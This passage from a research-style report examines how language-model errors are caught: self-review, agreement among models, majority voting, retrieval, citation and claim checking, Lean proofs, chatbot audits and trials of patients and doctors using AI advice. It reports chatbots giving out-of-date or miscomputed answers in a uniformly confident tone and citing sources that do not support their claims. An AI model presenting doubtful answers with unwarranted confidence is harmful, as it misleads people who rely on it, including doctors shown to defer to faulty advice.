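Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. If a system is right 90% of the time, review improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

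The smaller model's gain probably exaggerates what review can do. GPT-3.5 scored 76% on the same arithmetic test in 2023, so a starting score of 17% suggests that something in the setup held back the first answers. Huang and colleagues had found this problem in an earlier study, where review seemed to raise a score from 53% to 61%. A better initial instruction gave 82% without review, and adding review lowered the score to 75%.

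Self-review can also fail when a model misreads the question, because the model can't check its answer against a condition it has overlooked. For example, a model that mistakes the golden-sheep puzzle for the Monty Hall problem can go over its reasoning and find no fault in it.

### Asking a second model

A second model may detect a condition that the first one missed. But it is only partly outside help, because it was trained on much the same kind of text and doesn't check the answer against any record or measurement.

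*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models weaker than the marking model scored too high, because the errors they shared with it were marked correct.

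Tan and colleagues found a much lower rate of shared errors, but it isn't directly comparable with the 60%. In their study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated every time. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second, much larger model may have got right. A second model is therefore most useful when it has information the first lacks. If both give the same wrong answer, their agreement can make the error look more credible.

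### Why a majority can be wrong

Suppose a system collects five answers, each of which is wrong 20% of the time, and the wrong answer is always the same one. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when three, four or five answers are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If all five answers depend on the same reading of the question, and that reading is wrong 20% of the time, the majority answer is also wrong 20% of the time, which makes it no more accurate than a single answer.

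Five identical answers are wrong about once in a thousand times if the errors are independent, but one time in five if the answers rest on a shared reading, because then every vote is unanimous. Someone who sees the five answers can't tell which case applies.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all voters get the same one question in ten wrong, and their errors on the other nine are independent, at a rate that keeps each voter's overall error rate at 20%. A majority vote of five lowers the error rate to 11%, but no number of votes can lower it below 10%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

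The height of this floor depends on how closely the models' errors are related. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates it from correlations between open models of different families. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a vote with unlimited voters would still have an error rate of roughly 4% to 18%, which is 21% to 90% of a single voter's error rate. The range is wide, and it comes from a simplified model in which all voters are alike.

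*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Taking a vote would have been a good choice only for a lawyer who didn't know which model was best on Colombian law.

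### The 107 questions that every model missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical tests. All twelve missed the same 107 questions. The weakest model got 65% of the full set right. If all twelve had been that weak and had made independent errors, they would be expected to all miss the same question about 0.01 times, so the misses must have had common causes. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer, which anyone polling them would have taken as strong support for it.

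Some of these questions appear defective. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and another has a garbled correct option. A third asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage everyday tasks, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The answer key gives "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that the audit had flagged, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. For 65 of the 107 questions, the flag stood:

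| Verdict on the key | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 |
| Outdated | 1 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 22 |
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 24 |
| No flag stood | 42 |

The audit flagged none of 60 comparison questions that every model had answered correctly, so it wasn't rejecting keys at random. But the audit is also a second-model check, so it has the weakness described above. If Claude Opus 5.5 makes the same mistake as the twelve models, it will reject a correct key. No clinician has determined which of the flagged keys are wrong.

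The best candidates for real shared errors are the 35 questions, about 1% of the full set, where at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key's and the audit still accepted the key. The other cases are useful too, because many models agreeing against a key is a good reason to re-examine it. The Colombian test had similar faults. Some of its hardest questions were about a document the models had not received, and one option read "thirty percent (10%)".

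Voting did little to improve accuracy on the medical questions. All twelve models voting together scored 88.0% and cost about ten times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3%. The best committee of four scored 89.4%, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

### Guesses and misreadings

Repeated sampling works well for catching guesses that change from one sample to the next, such as a birthday the model never learned. There is less direct evidence about errors caused by misreading the question, because most of these studies used factual questions and didn't separate out those errors.

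Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car-wash question wrong every time, which suggests that at least some misreadings are very stable. Comparing five or ten of its answers would have shown no useful disagreement. Rewording a question may expose errors that repeating it does not.

Other misreadings may be less stable. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on puzzles set in worlds with altered rules, where a model could go wrong by applying real-world rules instead. The models' word probabilities were often more spread out on wrong answers than on right ones, which suggests some of these errors were closer to guesses than to a fixed habit. An internal check could catch some errors of that kind.

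If a system gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, it has good reason to abstain or ask what the user means. Agreement is a much weaker reason to trust the answer. It makes a random guess unlikely, but the system may have misread the question the same way each time.

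## How much does checking against outside facts help?

Outside checks catch many of the errors that a system repeats every time and so can't detect on its own. How many they catch depends on how strict the check is and whether the system interpreted the question correctly. In a hard 2026 test, web search cut one leading model's rate of unsupported claims from 60% to 30%. Proof checkers are far stricter, but they work for few questions and can't check whether a theorem is the one the user wanted.

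### Retrieval before answering

Retrieval is the least strict of these checks because it gives the system better material but doesn't test the answer. Usually, a program cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then turns the question into numbers the same way, finds the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those chunks to the model's input.

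Retrieval adds little where a model already knows the subject. On three fairly easy fact tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without web browsing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Real use is harder, and 4.5% of the same model's claims were wrong there even with browsing, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

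*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 much harder questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so a whole programming response failed if it contained an invented package or function. The table shows the share that failed.

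| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A true claim also fails the test if it cites the wrong source, and a model without search has to cite from memory. Part of the drop from 60.0% to 30.2% therefore comes from better citations, and the test doesn't measure how much the facts themselves improved. Two of the eight subject scores got worse with search, by 2.1 and 3.3 points, but differences that small could be chance, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

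Both models now have stronger successors, which probably fail less often. The trend was already visible in this test, where GPT-5.2 had an average failure rate of 58.8% without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8% for the earlier GPT-5.

Legal research companies once promised much more from retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested the LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but far from hallucination-free. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from this study, and Opus 4.5 with search still failed on 33.0% of claims. The figures aren't comparable, because one study counts answers and the other counts claims within answers, but search has clearly not solved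 the problem in law.

One reason is that a search can miss the right text. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for the shipbuilder Fincantieri's repair manuals, more than 100 documents with hundreds of procedures each. The correct procedure was often not the first result, and sometimes the search didn't return it at all. Two entries in one manual begin with the same symptom, missing vibration readings from a pump, but one tells the operator to check a cable and the other to replace the sensor. No search can tell which one applies unless the operator gives more detail. Rossi and colleagues conclude that such a system must always show its sources, so that operators can check a procedure before they carry it out.

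A search can also return the right text without the information needed to interpret it. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, studied a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some of its tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. When the researchers cut the report into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of the chunks with figures had no unit, so a model reading one could be wrong by a factor of 100 with no sign that anything was missing. A better chunking program copied the unit into nearly every chunk, but about 28% of the chunks still had no year.

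On 51 questions about the report, standard retrieval led to a right answer 15.7% of the time, and the best tuning raised this to 35.3%. An AI agent that searched for words and then read the surrounding lines answered 58.8% correctly. Ordinary keyword search did about as well as the agent, which suggests that matching by similar meaning was the weak part. Similarity doesn't help much in finding the right row among thousands of near-identical rows of figures.

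### When the document and the model disagree

In May 2024 Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that the answer was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread. They also say that the model "knew better", though nobody could have told this from the answer. A model can make the opposite error at least as easily, by relying on outdated memory instead of a correct document.

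To study these conflicts, Pham Van and Tran changed only the database facts supplied with each question. The facts were right, missing a necessary item, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong. As in AA-Omniscience, the score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They tested thirteen existing methods, and none did well on both right and wrong facts. With the model Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when those facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Methods that relied mainly on the model's memory avoided most of that loss but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

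Which rule is better depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose a method scores 70 with right documents and −60 with wrong ones. If a share π of the documents is right, its expected score is

70π − 60(1 − π)

That gives 57 points if 90% of the documents are right and −8 if only 40% are. Without documents, Qwen3.5 answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly, for a score of −1.2. Following the documents is therefore the better of these two rules if more than about 45% of them are right. A company can estimate that share for its own files, but the model can't estimate it from a single question.

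The size of the disagreement between a model and a document doesn't help settle which is right. AdaCAD, one of the thirteen methods, measures how much the document changes the model's predictions and gives the document more weight when the change is large. With wrong documents, this measure was nearly the same on average whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). In a separate set of 267 cases, Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly alone but was given wrong facts. With a simple instruction to read the facts and answer, it gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases, a rate kept low mostly by the model abstaining. With AdaCAD, the rate rose to 69.7%.

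Pham Van and Tran's method has the model write down what it knows and attaches a confidence to each item. It keeps the document's answer and the model's answer separate until a final step chooses one or abstains. When they gave it the true share of correct documents, it beat the best existing method at every mixture of correct and incorrect documents, by up to 26 points. Real users would have to estimate that share. The method also brought no gain on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, where only another source can show that the document is wrong.

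### Searching for each claim

In claim checking, a program splits the system's finished answer into short statements that each make sense alone, searches the web for each one, and has a language model judge whether the results support it. SAFE, a widely used version, runs five searches per statement and judges from the search-result snippets.

Because snippets leave out a lot, SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote. A vague snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim. Fan and colleagues wrote a checker that opens the full pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and searches again if it doesn't have enough evidence. They compared it with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims about research papers. On whether the source supported the claim, their checker agreed with the students' joint verdict 87.9% of the time,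 compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and the work took them about ten hours.

When a search finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false or just obscure. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented for the experiment and others real but little known. The models often abstained on the invented works but tended to give wrong answers about the real ones. The researchers attribute this to traces of the obscure works in the training text, which are enough to make a guess worthwhile. Those guesses are also the hardest to check, since there are few pages to check them against.

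Claim checking has a more basic weakness with questions that rest on a false premise. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that such questions caused errors in every model it tested. The checker examines only the answer, so it misses a false premise that appears only in the question. For example, a system asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark might reply that two of each kind went aboard. A search would find plenty of support for that statement, because it doesn't mention Moses. The checker would catch the error only if the answer named Moses instead of Noah.

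### Whether the cited source supports the claim

A stricter check tests whether the source the system cites supports the claim. In an example from *HalluHard*, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper it cited exists and the citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

This kind of failure is what search leaves behind. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of invented or incorrect citations from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two rates overlap, because an invented source can't support anything. Subtracting the citation failures from the total gives the share of claims that had a correct citation and still failed:

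| Research questions | Bad citation | Correct citation, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search corrected most of the citations but barely changed the middle column. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, while Claude tended to cite encyclopedic pages. Their explanation is plausible, but Fan and colleagues didn't test it by giving the models the full papers.

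A reader who checks only that each cited source exists would catch 7.0 of the 29.6 failures per 100 claims from Opus 4.5 with search, or about a quarter. The same check would catch about an eighth of GPT-5.2's failures. Looking up case names exposes the invented citations that some lawyers have filed in court, but it doesn't show whether the system has described a real case correctly.

Citations can also mislead the models that read them. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with a real citation, a made-up one or none. Both kinds of citation raised the hallucination rate when averaged over all models and types of claim. Even real citations attached to true claims raised it in six of the seven models, by 3 to 16 percentage points. Made-up citations lowered the rate for three models in some conditions. Still, a model that checks answers should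 get the text of the source and not just its name.

Even a perfect test of whether a source supports an answer can't show that the source is right, so the advice about glue would have passed. Tamang and colleagues count an answer as grounded if every figure in it appears verbatim in the lines the system read. A simple program can check this, but an answer that changes a figure from lakh to crore still passes because the digits match.

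### Looking up records and running code

Some answers can be checked against an official list. Programmers build on packages, ready-made software that anyone can download from a public registry, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named were invented. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best result had barely changed in two years. Still, looking up a name in the registry takes a fraction of a second and gives a definite answer.

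But a registry lookup only shows that a package with that name exists. The package may not do what the task requires. An attacker can also register a name that models often invent and wait for people to install it, in which case the lookup will succeed even though the package is harmful.

The records used for checking can be wrong too. In the Gujarat report, Tamang and colleagues found loans with a printed interest rate of 11.00%. The program that converted the PDF to text had put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so the text read 1100. A system that found the right loan and copied the figure exactly would report 1100%. Such errors affected only 0.09% of the rows with figures, but they were concentrated in a few tables, so a question about one of those tables would be likely to involve an error.

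Running a program tests more than a lookup can. In *HalluHard*, invented functions were more common than invented packages. One of its examples is a call to a function named read_jsonl in pandas, a real and popular package that has no such function. The registry would raise no objection, but the program would stop with an error as soon as it reached that line. (Fan and colleagues didn't run the code themselves. They had a language model with web search review it.)

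Code that runs without an error can still compute the wrong thing, so programmers also write tests that compare its output with a known result. Suppose a manager asks for the average salary excluding interns. Three employees earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and an intern earns $12,000, so the right answer is $40,000. A program that ignores the condition about interns would run without an error but return $33,000.

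Whether a test exposes this depends on who writes it. If the same model writes the test from the same misreading, the expected answer will be $33,000 and the program will pass. If the manager works out the expected answer by hand, the test will fail and reveal the missed condition. Database queries, such as the earlier count of customers, have the same limitation.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest check. In Lean, the proof checker used for several AI proofs of 2026, people or programs write a statement and its proof as code. A small core program then verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, how long it is, or how confident its author was. Lean also flags unfinished steps and can list the assumptions behind a proof, so an author can't easily add one unnoticed.

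With all the weaker checks, a person or a language model has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Lean can check a proof without that judgement, but it can't verify that the formal statement means what people intended.

A short example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose someone asks whether a bank account can ever go below zero, and a system writes this statement in Lean:

for all natural numbers b and w, b − w ≥ 0

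Here b is the balance and w is the withdrawal. Natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 3 − 5 for natural numbers as 0. The statement is therefore true, and the proof takes one line. With integers, which can be negative, 3 − 5 is −2 and the statement is false. The system could reply that the account can never go below zero and attach a valid, machine-checked proof, even though an account with $3 and no limit on withdrawals can go below zero.

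People therefore have to read the statement, and the definitions it depends on, before they rely on the result. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and many mathematicians know what it should be. They can compare a page or so of definitions with the textbooks and let the machine check the proof. But an everyday question has no standard formal version. If the system that misread the question also translates it into Lean, the statement will contain the mistake before the checking starts.

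### How misreadings change the error rate

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. An outside check catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. It accepts 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones, which reduces the error rate from 10% of all answers to 2.3% of accepted answers (20/875).

Now suppose half of the errors are misreadings and the check passes all of them, because each answer is correct for the question as the system read it. The check catches 40 of the other 50 errors, which leaves 60 wrong answers among 915 accepted ones, or 6.6%. The table adds two possible improvements.

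| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Check catches 80% of all errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Check catches 80% of other errors but no misreadings | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Check catches all other errors but no misreadings | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Check catches 80% of other errors, and a second check catches half of the misreadings | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |

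Making the first check perfect lowers the error rate by only about one percentage point. Adding a second check that catches half of the misreadings lowers it by 2.7 points, if the second check doesn't reject any additional right answers.

These numbers are invented, and the true share of misreadings varies between systems and is mostly unknown. The example also shows why a published catch rate can be misleading. A check that catches 80% of errors when a company tests it on clear factual questions would catch only 40% in the third row, where half of the errors are of a kind the company never tested.

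### Checking the answer and checking the reading

An answer can pass a check against outside facts even when the system has misread the question. Checking the reading is a separate step, which compares the question the system answered with the one the user asked. In the car-wash example from earlier, a system that recommends walking might add that the car wash is 100 metres away, that the walk takes a minute or two, and that driving such a short distance wastes fuel. Maps and fuel records would confirm all of these claims, but the recommendation would still be wrong because the user needs to have the car at the car wash.

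"Toronto" is a more complicated case than it first appears. A list of U.S. cities exposes the error only if the system treats the category as a condition, which Watson's type scoring did not do. But the clue had two other conditions, and Toronto fails those as well:

| Condition | Toronto, Ontario | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| It is a U.S. city | No | Yes |
| Its largest airport has the name of a World War II hero | No (Pearson) | Yes (O'Hare) |
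| Its second largest has the name of a World War II battle | No (Bishop) | Yes (Midway) |

A lookup of airport names would therefore have ruled out Toronto even without checking that the city was in the United States, but only if the system had interpreted at least one half of the clue correctly. Checking an answer can make up for a missed condition when the wrong answer also breaks a condition that the system identified. The dangerous misreadings are those where the answer satisfies every condition except the missed one, as with the salary that includes the intern.

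The conditions for checking a system's reading of a question must come from outside the system. The person asking can list them before seeing any answer, or work out one expected result by hand, as in the salary example. A company can define words like "customer" in advance. It takes less work to have the system state its reading in the answer. If it says "12,400 people have registered an account" instead of "We have 12,400 customers," anyone who wanted the number of buyers can notice the difference.

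That method works for ambiguous words but less well for missed conditions. A system that has overlooked the interns will write "the average salary is $33,000", which doesn't show what it left out. For the user to catch the error, the system would have to list the conditions it applied, and the user would have to notice that one is missing. Such a list can help, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation before answering the car-wash question. But the system bases the list and the answer on the same reading of the question, and when the list leaves out the car, only someone who knows why the person is going to the car wash can correct it.

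## How often do such errors reach people, and do people catch them?

Public chatbots regularly give people wrong answers, and many people, including doctors and lawyers working in their own fields, miss many of them. Independent figures for everyday use are hard to find because the organisations that audit chatbots choose their own questions.

### Audits of public chatbots

From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and doubts, timeliness, consistency and balance. The results, published in October in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, were mixed, but many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false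 claims about the more sensitive topics.

One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out where the number came from, as the Turkish news site TRT Haber reports:

14,526 (arrivals up to 1 August) − 2,316 (arrivals in July) = 12,210

Gemini subtracted correctly, but the first figure includes arrivals on 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August, slightly different from the period in the question. The extra day may not matter to most readers, but someone who saw only the number couldn't tell that Gemini had calculated it and that it wasn't an official statistic.

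Full Fact also asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they answered 2022, when the women's team also won it, so the likely cause is outdated knowledge rather than a misreading of the question. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer might change the next day.

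Out-of-date answers were a recurring problem. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Some models also described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. That error is closer to a misreading, because the right answer depended on the part of the UK, which the question didn't specify. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date.

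Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix such errors. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave false information about fake content and online rumours both before and after the charity wrote about them.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They rated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC. The guide lists "over-confident tone" as a fault.

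The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They include attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three products were each below 25%. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini alone produced more than half of the sourcing problems. The overall figure is therefore a poor estimate for any one product. It also includes correct answers with misleading sources, so it isn't the share of answers that were wrong.

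ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes an encouraging drop in significant problems in answers to questions about BBC news, from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the EBU study. The 37% is lower than the EBU study's overall 45%, presumably because it covers only the BBC's part of the audit. Counting minor faults as well, 81% of all answers in the EBU study had at least one problem.

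Health audits tend to be smaller and narrower. Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, put 24 questions to five public chatbots about acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. They rated the answers for quality of information, readability and visible signs of transparency. They gave each question a single intent, which makes the ratings easier to compare. But real patients run several questions together and leave out symptoms, so the study can measure how well a chatbot explains a disease but not whether it can work out what a worried person is asking.

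### What an audit's error rate means

An audit can show that a public product makes a certain kind of error and, if the auditors repeat their questions, whether the error persists. The overall error rate they measure depends heavily on which questions they ask.

A study by University College London for UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, shows how much the mix of questions can change the error rate. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, models answered plain questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time. Their accuracy was 33.8% on questions about the combined effect of two climate policies, where the researchers checked the answers against a simulation. An audit with equal numbers of both kinds of question would report an error rate of about 38%. If only one question in twenty were about combined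 policies, the same models would have an error rate of about 13%. Neither figure is a good guide to everyday use unless people ask the two kinds of question in similar proportions.

Accuracy in the study also differed by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so an audit in English alone would overstate the accuracy Swahili speakers get.

Full Fact's questions lean towards British public life, where rules and figures change often, and the EBU's were about news. Both are reasonable choices for organisations that want to find faults, but people also ask chatbots for recipes, translations and help with emails. The laboratory tests of altered puzzles are even less typical of ordinary use because their designers look for questions that models get wrong, so failing half of those questions doesn't mean that a model fails half the time in ordinary use.

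Companies can measure everyday error more directly because they have the conversations. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5, that 4.5% of its claims in real ChatGPT use were wrong even with web browsing, looks far better than the EBU's 45%. Part of the difference comes from counting claims instead of answers. If an answer contains ten claims and each has an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

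1 − 0.955¹⁰ = 37%

Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the true share of answers with a mistake lower than if errors were spread evenly. Still, many answers can contain a mistake even when the error rate per claim is low.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Developers have since replaced the models behind the assistants that the EBU tested in the summer of 2025. Auditors who question a model through its API may also be testing a different version from the one people get in the app.

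### Members of the public with a medical question

Audits record what a chatbot tells people, but finding out what people do with its answers takes a different kind of study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem, such as a persistent headache, and imagined having it at home. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms.

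Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

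The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbots did alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the best course of action. The control group did about as well on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

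The information got lost at two points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Only 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. This explains much of the drop from the first row of the table to the second.

A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of participants' conversations with the chatbots, but only about a third of the final responses included one. So about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition left it out, or more if some thought of one without the chatbot's help. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

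Some of the chatbots' own errors were misreadings. In two of the 30 conversations, the model wrote mostly about one term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In a more serious example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly sent one of them to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person had no way of knowing that a slightly different message would have got the opposite advice.

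A few participants caught errors. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently held back a piece of information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, a crude but clever outside check. Two others seem to have relied on the model's manner; one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial took place in 2024, and current models are much better. They may also be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would address the first of the two losses. But higher scores on medical exams wouldn't be enough to show that, because Bean and colleagues found that each model's results on exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to its results in the trial. Tests in which language models played the patients didn't predict the human results well either.

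### Doctors given faulty advice

Members of the public might miss errors simply because they don't know enough medicine. Doctors know more, but they are also prone to automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models existed, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

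In the review's clearest example, a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
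|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The drop in accuracy is probably larger than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers built up trust first and then made the system wrong on 30% of the images. Radiologists who worked with such a system for weeks might learn to distrust it. The study used no real AI product, so it measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from one.

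A trial in Pakistan tested the same problem with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half got the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

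Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with faulty advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the other three were unaffected, the loss in the cases with faulty advice was about twice as large, or 28 points, and the doctors' first choice was still right in about 62% of those cases. So although the errors clearly did harm, many doctors resisted them or never looked at the advice. With only 22 doctors in each group, all from one country, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

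The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

### Trials in which doctors did better with AI

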